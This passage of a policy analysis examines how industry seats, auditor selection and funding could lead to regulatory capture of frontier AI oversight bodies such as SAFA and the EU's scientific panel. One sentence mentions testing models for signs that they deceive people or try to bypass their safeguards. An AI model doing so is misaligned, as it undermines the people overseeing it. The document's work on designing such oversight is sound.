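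The history of SB 813 is a small test of the claim that industry cooperates when it is given seats. TechNet opposed the 2025 version partly because it thought industry had too small a role. It also opposed the June 2026 version, which had two business seats, because California's idea of best practice might conflict with other states'. BSA welcomed the amendments that removed both the seats and the standards. These groups seem to have cared more about what the commission could do than about who sat on it.

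But trade associations don't speak for all their members on every bill. By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would make the largest developers pay for yearly audits. A seat might have mattered more to the two companies than to TechNet, since they expected to face audits anyway.

The signed act doesn't require audits. Under its terms, no developer has to hire an IVO to operate in California, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework. A developer that dislikes the agency's criteria can therefore ignore them, so it has less reason to capture the agency, but the public is also less protected.

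### The EU's panel and forum

The EU's AI Act created separate bodies for independent experts and interested parties. The experts sit on a Scientific Panel, which helps with enforcement, while companies can argue for what they want in an Advisory Forum.

Article 68 of the Act requires members of the panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose the panel's 60 members from experts who applied through an open call. They took up their appointments in 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to ensure a fair balance of genders and countries.

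The independence rule covers companies that provide AI, but not those that only use it. As written, it would let an expert employed by a bank join the panel even if the bank bought all its AI from a large developer. The public declarations should at least reveal such a connection.

The panel cannot punish a company, but it can raise concerns without being asked. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. Because this gives the panel a form of agenda control, developers with enough seats on it could have stopped an alert before it reached the Commission.

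Keeping developers off the panel deprives it of some of their knowledge, since the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it. To compensate, the Act lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel can get documents this way without giving the developer a seat, but it has to know what to ask for, whereas an insider could volunteer a problem that nobody outside the company had thought of.

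Article 67 requires the Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and to balance small and larger companies among its commercial members. The Commission appoints members for an initial two years, except that the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and its three main standards organisations are permanent members.

The Act doesn't define "balanced" as a number. If it means equal, companies and their associations should have about half the appointed places, a larger share than the two sevenths in California's draft. This is less worrying because the forum only gives opinions, and a company that wins an argument there still has to convince the Commission. Companies have more to gain from influencing the standards organisations. Company engineers help write the technical standards, and a product that meets the official ones is legally presumed to comply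 with the Act.

### American advisory boards

The United States has tended to invite the heads of AI companies to advise the government directly. In April 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, appointed 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board that would advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Thirteen members ran companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent. The others included academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials.

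The board helped the department produce voluntary recommendations in November 2024. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, and the board's work stopped. The board had advised on voluntary measures for nine months, which is too little to show whether its majority of executives did any harm.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers far more than AI. Under a January 2025 executive order, the president chooses all of its members, up to 24. The members Donald Trump named in March 2026 were mostly technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

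Neither board could set a rule or grant a licence, so a majority of votes mattered much less than it does on a dental board. The members' access to senior officials probably mattered more. Regular meetings with the same executives could lead to cultural capture. But an administration that fills a council with executives may already have agreed with them, in which case the council is a result of industry's influence rather than the cause.

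### Who picks the auditor

The Great American AI Act would let a developer choose the auditor who examines it, even if the developer has no seat on any board. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which is a text published for comment before anyone formally introduces a bill.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, write their rules on conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licences of bad ones. Large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have to retain a licensed IVO of their choice twice a year and let it see unredacted records and talk to their staff.

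This reverses the binding list, since the government draws up the list and the company picks from it. Suppose the Center licenses ten auditors, numbered from 1, the strictest, to 10, the most lenient. A developer that wants an easy audit and knows how lenient each auditor is will choose number 10. If the Center raises its standards and refuses to license the three most lenient, the developer will choose number 7. If the Center keeps all ten and assigns one at random, the assigned auditor's number will average 5.5.

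FINRA's arbitration customers can strike out some of the proposed arbitrators, but under the draft nobody could strike out a developer's auditor. The whole list of auditors could also become more lenient over time, as the roster of arbitrators does in Egan and colleagues' model. According to CalMatters, the Senate's 2025 analysis of SB 813 similarly predicted that private certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

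Some developers may prefer a strict auditor, because a clean report from a firm known for leniency might not persuade a court, an insurer or a large customer. A developer that has spent heavily on safety would also want a report people believe. These incentives work only if outsiders can tell which auditors are strict.

The federal draft would help with this, though mainly by informing the government. The Center would receive the results of every audit, so it could notice an auditor that never finds anything wrong, and it could refer problems to the attorney general. But it would publish only summaries of the findings across all audits. California's act requires IVOs to report each year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but not on what their audits found.

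California also loosened the act's rule on financial ties just before passing it. Amendments on 24 August defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Two days later, further amendments dropped the word "financial" and let IVOs accept payment from the company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The stricter wording may have been unworkable, since an auditor funded by its clients' fees depends on them to some extent, and the state offered no other funding. But the ban on paying for results doesn't remove the incentive to please clients, because an auditor that charges the same fee whatever it finds may still expect to lose a client after an unfavorable report.

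The Illinois bill, which the legislature passed in May 2026, has the same weakness. Large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would hire their own auditors. The auditor would have to disclose conflicts of interest and name the staff who did the work, and the developer would have to publish a summary of the findings. These disclosures would let others discount a report from an auditor with a conflict of interest, but they wouldn't stop the developer from hiring that auditor.

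Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 goes further on money by suggesting government grants or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. It would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with the developer's risk report. But developers would still hire their evaluators, so a developer that was criticised could choose a more agreeable one next time.

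## The AI developers' plan for a FINRA-style standards authority

If one body tested every developer's models, no developer could choose a more lenient auditor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, overseen by the federal government, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to set up a standards body without government oversight.

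### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis suggested a private "Standards Body" under federal supervision, like FINRA. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would have to pay leading scientists and buy a lot of computing power. The body would design tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

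The body would also decide which models to test. It would set threshold scores on a group of benchmarks and update them as AI improved. Any model that reached them would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

At first, developers would share their frontier models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". That wording sets no minimum, so a company could technically comply by sharing its model the night before launch. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The labs would help develop the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

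Hassabis was partly reacting to a chaotic month. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-vetted partners.

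### Why a compulsory pass is a licence

Hassabis's last step, making a pass compulsory, would create a licence, though he doesn't use the word. While testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model that fails and accept the criticism, but once a pass is compulsory, the developer needs the body's permission to do business. The body would license each model rather than each company, much as the FDA approves individual drugs, but the difference is small for a company that depends on one model.

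The Standards Body would then control entry to the market, and it could affect competition even without failing anyone. Suppose the leading models score 90 on its benchmarks, a newcomer's model scores 70, and the threshold for mandatory testing is 80. The newcomer can release its model whenever it likes. If the body lowers the threshold to 65, the newcomer has to go through the tests and hire staff to manage the process, which the leading companies already have. The body might have an excellent reason for the change, since a model that scores 70 may be good enough to help with a cyberattack. But the leading companies would benefit whatever the reason, so outsiders would find it hard to tell why the board had lowered the threshold.

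The body would also learn what every unreleased model can do. A board member who works for one laboratory might find out weeks before release that a rival's model is much better at programming, and that laboratory could then cut its prices or launch its own model sooner.

A private body can't make its tests compulsory by itself. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law gives it that role. After the Alpine case, a court might also want a federal agency to be able to review any decision to keep a model off the market, although refusing a new product is less drastic than closing a business. The proposed power to coordinate a slowdown would need legal support too, since agreements between rivals to delay their products generally raise problems under competition law.

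### A board with no stated appointing authority

Hassabis wrote that the board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI, where developers let others download and modify their models. He told Axios that most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and that they would be joined by representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

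He did not say in the essay who would nominate or appoint any of these people. If a federal agency chose the experts freely, the labs would have no formal influence over the majority. If the agency had to choose from a list drawn up by the labs, the labs could, without changing the division of seats, fill the independent seats with distinguished scientists who sincerely think the tests should be easy.

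It also isn't clear who would count as independent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the industry's best-known critics, worked at Google until 2023 and has since warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He would qualify under a one-year rule like the one for FINRA's public governors, but so would an executive who had left a lab thirteen months earlier and hoped to return. A ban on all industry experience, like the one for FINRA's public arbitrators, would exclude both.

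### The White House draft

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Hassabis had briefed the administration for months before he published, and other AI executives quickly supported him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called the essay important, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

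Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

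Taken literally, that condition gave a veto to whichever large company least wanted oversight. Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), so a consensus that included Meta was unlikely.

The episode also complicates Stigler's account, in which an industry gets the regulation it wants, because three of the largest developers wanted a regulator while Meta and Nvidia did not. If the draft order would have served the three developers at the public's expense, its failure prevented capture. If it would have made AI safer, Zuckerberg and Huang helped to block a useful regulator. It is hard to tell which is true without the text of the order.

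### Three companies go ahead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

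On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from this one report, which relied on unnamed sources.

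Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest English summary of the plan. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and define what the labs' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. The companies' working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to, because they thought the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

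This body is much weaker than the one Hassabis described. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers, and nothing in the reports suggests that it could stop a release. A capable but reckless company could also decline to join.

SAFA still matters because the White House asked for industry consensus before it would act, and it might later adopt whatever the industry agreed on. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government. If they get one, the people who chose SAFA's first leaders will have chosen an official regulator's leaders when the job looked less important.

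The working group itself seems to have been choosing the authority's leaders. For chief executive, it had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Its shortlist for chair reportedly included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg. According to 李, some of those under consideration had not been formally approached.

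These candidates come from both parties and several are well known, so they wouldn't necessarily do as the companies asked. But the companies drew up the list without needing outside approval. FINRA's first public governors similarly owed their seats to the merging regulators, but their board started with an existing rulebook and SEC oversight, whereas SAFA's leaders would start with neither.

The definition of independence matters for two possible scientific advisers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes. Christiano advises the federal testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and SAFA might set the qualifications for that work. Both know a great deal about the risks of AI, but a strict rule would still keep Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI and Barnes out of decisions about which evaluators qualify.

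### Where the plan stood in December 2026

By 4 December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, published by-laws or named a board. It therefore isn't known how SAFA would choose its members, whether any seats would go to the public, or whether the founders would keep a right to nominate. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted a body "before year-end". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He says he will spend more time on policy.

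The government has meanwhile pursued voluntary commitments. In September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unless SAFA moves very quickly, the companies will hire their first auditors before it decides what qualifications an auditor needs.

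### Speed, talent and money

Supporters say a private body could keep up with the technology. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter and drop benchmarks once models had mastered them, while a federal agency can easily take more than a year to change a rule. But a standards body that needed a federal agency to approve its new rules, as FINRA does, would lose some of that speed. SAFA could act fastest because it would have no supervisor, but that lack of supervision is also the main reason to worry about it. So far it hasn't been especially quick, although a bill in Congress might well have taken longer.

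The argument about talent is stronger, because a private body could pay staff more than the civil service does. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticises the FINRA model but agrees that people able to test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. Two of its three co-authors held senior AI posts in federal agencies. However, the new body would probably hire many of its testers from the labs, and some would expect to go back. Those employees would write and run the tests, so their hopes of returning to a lab could weaken the body's oversight even if every board member were independent.

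Testing frontier models is expensive, and the AI companies can afford it. That justifies charging them but not giving them seats. Drug companies' fees pay for a large part of the FDA's work on new medicines, but those companies have no right to nominate the officials who approve their drugs. The AI companies might refuse to fund a body in which they had no say, but they could do so only while payment is voluntary.

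### Paying the examiner

The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded standards body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

A single standards body would be safer in that respect, because a lab that failed its tests would have nowhere else to go. But if membership is voluntary, companies can stop funding the body. Suppose three companies each pay SAFA $100 million a year, and one of them stops paying after a damaging report. SAFA loses a third of its budget, and its staff will have a reason to soften the next report. A compulsory fee would solve the problem, but only the government could impose one.

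The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating three jobs: writing the safety specifications, running the testing infrastructure and evaluating the models. No industry money would go towards the specifications. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. This is sensible because a developer gains less from paying for computers than from paying the people who define "safe". But someone else would have to pay those people, and the government may not agree on a budget for this, since it couldn't agree on an executive order.

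SAFA would set the auditors' qualifications. If each lab still chose its own auditor, the rating agencies would be a closer match for these auditors, and the labs would also have helped write the standard their auditors had to meet.

### Public members who drift

Even a board with a public majority, like FINRA's, can suffer from what the Council on Foreign Relations article calls "composition drift". The public representatives' conflicts of interest can change over time and move the board away from the public's priorities.

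AI board members could quickly lose their independence after they are appointed. A professor might join the board with no ties to any lab. Two years later, one lab gives her department free computing power, another hires three of her students, and she starts a company that needs access to a third lab's model. She may never take a bribe or change her mind about a particular test, but a board with several members like her is much less independent than when they joined. Rules that only check people when they are appointed would miss these new ties. The Federal Reserve's rule that some directors must sell newly forbidden shares or resign within 60 days is a better model, although a department's reliance on a lab's computing power is harder to undo than share ownership.

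Secrecy could have a similar effect on who makes decisions. As the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, tests of frontier models will produce findings that are national security secrets, and a body with early access to every lab's models will be a prime target for spies. Suppose a board has eleven members, six of them independent. If three of the independents lack security clearance and have to leave when the board discusses secret results, the five other members can outvote the three remaining independents. Requiring public members to get clearance before they take their seats may solve this, but it would let the government keep out people it disliked.

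### Smaller and open-weight developers

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups would find much harder. Hassabis's answer is to exempt start-ups and universities whose models stay below the frontier. This would help most small companies, but a start-up would lose its exemption just when its model became good enough to compete with those of the leading companies, which is when those companies would have the most to gain from slowing it down.

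Under Hassabis's plan, labs would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own computers, but open-weight developers let anyone download a model's trained parameters and can't recall those copies, however much they spend. A rule that every model must be fixable after release would therefore keep open-weight models off the market.

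The rule might still be right. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be available in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. The rule would suit the incumbents, like the lift board's rule against lifts without cables, but here the danger might be real. A board with no open-weight developers would be badly placed to judge whether a less drastic rule would be enough.

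Hassabis would have given open-source developers at least one seat. SAFA's membership rules were undecided in September. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join its first evaluations, though its standards might apply to them later. In that case, they could face tests that their three biggest competitors had designed without them.

Foreign developers are even harder to oversee. TechCentral observes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit their models. The United States could forbid American businesses to deploy untested Chinese models but would have trouble stopping individuals from downloading them. If American developers were the only ones who submitted their models, they would have a good reason to press for easier tests.

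### Amodei's aviation agency

In a June essay, Amodei argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. The AI agency would have legal power to block unsafe models. Axios reports that Amodei wants it to have this power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international body that would certify countries as well as companies.

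| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees a private body | None at first | Runs the agency |
| Power to block a release | Later, if tests become compulsory | None reported | From the first day |
| Who chooses the leaders | Not stated | The companies, it seems | Normally the president, with the Senate's consent |

Amodei's plan would take away the labs' most direct way to choose their overseers, because industry doesn't usually nominate the heads of federal agencies, but it wouldn't rule out capture. The FAA had too few engineers to check everything itself and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had not properly told the FAA about the software involved. An AI agency that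 couldn't hire enough experts might likewise have to rely on the labs' staff.

A federal agency can also be too close to the president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The freezing of Anthropic's models in June shows how suddenly an administration can act against a company. But a body whose leaders owe their jobs to three AI companies isn't independent either. To address Gadinis's concern, someone other than the president or the labs would have to make the appointments.

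### What to look for in the by-laws

If SAFA publishes by-laws, the number of independent seats will probably get the most attention. It won't be enough to judge the risk of capture, which also depends on the answers to these questions:

- Who nominates and who appoints each member, including the first board, and can anyone outside the companies reject a name?
- Which shares, grants, consulting jobs and past employers disqualify an independent member, and what happens if she acquires such a tie while in office?
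- How many independent members must be present for a vote, and can all of them see classified results?
- Who sets the threshold for a frontier model, and do smaller and open-weight developers have a vote on it?
- Which board members can see a rival's unreleased model or its test results?
- Who decides that a model has failed, how long may that take, and who hears the appeal?
- How does the body set its fees, and can a company withhold them after a bad result?
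- Who hires and dismisses the chief executive, and how soon may senior staff go to work for a lab?
- Does the body publish its votes, its test results and its members' disagreements?
- Who can change the by-laws? If the three founders could rewrite them on their own, the other answers would hold only for as long as the founders wanted them to.

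## What the cases imply for a frontier AI licensing board

The table compares the five older regimes on features that any licensing board for frontier AI developers would also have to settle.

| Regime | How industry members get seats | Industry's share of seats | Do they vote? | Outside supervision | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and dental boards | Usually the governor fills reserved seats; some boards use society lists or elections | A majority on nearly all boards | Yes | None in the North Carolina case; varies by state | Strong on one case of capture, weak on nomination rules |
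| Federal Reserve Banks | Member banks elect six of nine directors | Three of nine may work for banks | Yes, but not on supervision | Board of Governors | Fairly good on information, weak on leniency |
| FINRA | Firms elect seven governors; the board picks three | 10 of 22 | Yes | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Strong on choosing arbitrators, thin on governors |
| FDA advisory committees | Companies agree on a person | Usually one seat | Only on procedure | FDA makes the decisions | Moderate on voting experts, none on industry representatives |
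| Fishery councils | Secretary of Commerce picks from governors' lists | 78% of appointed seats | Yes | NOAA Fisheries reviews plans; scientists cap catches | Fairly good on the cap, weak on membership |

None of these regimes changed how industry members got their seats while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence on nomination rights is poor. Britain's General Medical Council came close when it stopped electing its doctor members, but it had changed its standard of proof only months earlier. The evidence on how industry members behave in office is better.

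North Carolina's dentists did the clearest harm, through letters that nobody else had to approve. A supervisor doesn't solve this problem if it can let bad decisions through, as NOAA Fisheries did when it approved the Gulf council's mackerel quota. The scientists' catch limit binds a council without any official having to challenge it.

Brokerage firms choosing arbitrators and bankers buying shares while on Reserve Bank boards both seem to have benefited from knowing more than other people. In both cases, the industry's gains had little to do with having a vote on the regulator's decisions.

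The harms differ too. Dentists shut out cheaper competitors, while fishers let each other catch too much. A board that licenses AI models could fail in either way, by approving a large developer's dangerous model or by refusing a newcomer's safe one. A safeguard against approving dangerous models may not stop the board from refusing safe ones.

### What frontier AI changes

North Carolina had thousands of dentists, so a dentist elected to the state's dental board didn't represent any particular practice. A frontier AI board might regulate five or six companies. If it had three industry seats, everyone would know which company each nominee came from, and some companies would have no nominee. Almost every licence application would come from a nominee's employer or one of its rivals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that billions of dollars and a major company's competitive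 position could depend on one decision by such a body.

Rival nominees could be more useful because they can correct each other's claims, as competing engineers are expected to do under California's act. But a nominee also gains if a rival's launch slips by a month. Two companies' nominees may instead go easy on each other's models, as the architects and engineers on Colorado's joint board could with each other's rules.

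A dental board can recruit a retired dentist, but few people outside the developers have tested a frontier model. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are ill-suited to detecting these models' risks or judging the labs' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders also struggle to gain experience because companies decide who may test each new release and make testers sign non-disclosure agreements, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes.

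Many AI employees also own part of their company. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company would have $20 million in shares. A licensing decision that raised the share price by 5 per cent would be worth $1 million to her. Leaving her job to join the board wouldn't remove the conflict if she kept the shares, so a rule like FINRA's one-year gap for public governors wouldn't prevent it.

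Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He evidently thought people would trust him more without the equity.

Secrecy would make capture harder to prove. Anyone alleging capture has to show that a decision moved away from the public interest, and the best evidence might be a classified test of what a model can do. If the board licensed the model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been lenient or had seen good results.

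AI also changes much faster than dentistry or fishing. A researcher who left a laboratory two years ago may never have worked with the methods behind its newest model, so current employees have knowledge that is hard to replace. This pace also means that a board can weaken its rules by not updating them, because a dangerous new model may pass a test that was hard enough for last year's models.

### What studies of influence on AI policy have found

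Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how companies were influencing American AI policy. They held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

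| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and jobs | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only convenient ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
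| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. None suggested that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of governing bodies. That finding is out of date, because by September 2026 three developers were reportedly choosing leaders for their own standards authority.

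The sample was small and not random, and seeing a table of mechanisms may have prompted interviewees to mention some they wouldn't have thought of. The counts show what worried these experts, which may differ from what changed policy. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. If a licensing board's statute doesn't rank these goals, it will be hard to tell whether the board has drifted from them.

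*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten instances involved people moving between government and companies, and in four of those the officials kept a stake in a company while in office. Those four cases are a reason to consider a divestment rule, but the totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Moves between government and companies appeared in 24 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 5 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles.

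Two people labelled each article separately, and on 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Some of the mechanisms, such as companies complaining that rules are unfair, can occur without any change in policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture there is.

The main argument for industry seats is that companies have knowledge the board needs, so it matters how much of that knowledge they volunteer without a seat. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate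 of businesses.

These results give little support to the fear that companies swamp regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. They also suggest that a board waiting for written comments won't learn much of what companies know. But citations are a rough measure of knowledge. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and many of the businesses probably don't build AI models.

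### A board with nine seats

Suppose developers nominate three of the nine members of a frontier AI board. The other six members have positions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the scale from 0 (strict) to 1 (lax). As in the lift example, the public wants 0.3 and the median member decides.

The developers submit a binding list on which every nominee has a laxity of 0.8. If the list were open, the appointing authority could reject names and would accept nobody laxer than 0.4. The third column shows the result if the nominees can speak but not vote.

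| What happens to the other six members | Binding list, nominees at 0.8 | Open list, nominees at 0.4 | Nominees without votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The two strictest leave | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The member at 0.4 and one at 0.3 drift to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The last two figures in the third column assume the existing rule is at 0.3. Any looser rule then fails because the remaining voters split evenly over it.

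With a full board, three lax nominees move the result by only 0.1. But they need just two more votes for a majority, or fewer if public seats are empty or members without security clearance have to leave the room.

With the lift example's error variances (0.01 with industry knowledge, 0.04 without it), the public's loss under the binding list rises from 0.02 to 0.05 if the strict members leave, and to 0.26 if two members' views drift. The loss would be 0.04 if the nominees had no vote and told the board nothing useful. Giving the companies votes in exchange for their knowledge therefore benefits the public only while the other six members stay and keep their views.

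The open list is safer, but it only controls who joins the board. If two of the three nominees moved from 0.4 to 0.8 after the other two members had drifted, the median would be 0.5.

Requiring six votes to change a rule would keep the nominees from loosening a rule set at 0.3, since only five members want anything looser, but it could also keep a rule lax once models improve. If a rule that used to work like 0.3 came to work like 0.6, the five strictest members would vote to restore 0.3. The member at 0.5 and the three nominees would vote against, and the rule would stay lax because the change was one vote short.

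The scale also leaves out rivalry between developers. A nominee at 0.8 on general rules might act as if she were at 0 when a competitor applies for a licence. If the applicant's own nominee did not take part and the other two behaved this way, the middle of the board would fall between 0.2 and 0.3. Rivalry, which is a bad reason to be strict, would then make the board a little stricter than the public wants.

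### Rejecting names

None of the older regimes allows a direct comparison between open and binding lists, so the case for a right to reject names is mostly theoretical. The fishery councils provide a little evidence for it, since NOAA Fisheries couldn't get the mix of members it wanted from the governors' lists. On an AI board, the appointing authority would also need the power to fill a seat temporarily, as the lift minister did.

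An official may reject a candidate for bad reasons. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

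If the Post's sources were right, the government gave up someone with experience inside two frontier laboratories. It is hard to tell whether officials objected to his ties to industry in general or to a company they disliked.

A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, would give officials much less power. Developers would elect the industry members of a self-regulatory organisation's board. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would protect them from a president with a grudge, but it would also prevent anyone outside the board from removing members if industry captured it.

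A public official could instead be allowed to reject nominees but not to dismiss members for an unwelcome vote. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. They belong to the board that reviews Meta's decisions about what its users may post, so they are partly recommending their own model. They would also let an oversight body control its own membership. That stops a company from packing it later, but a bias among the first members could last for decades.

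### Letting opponents nominate

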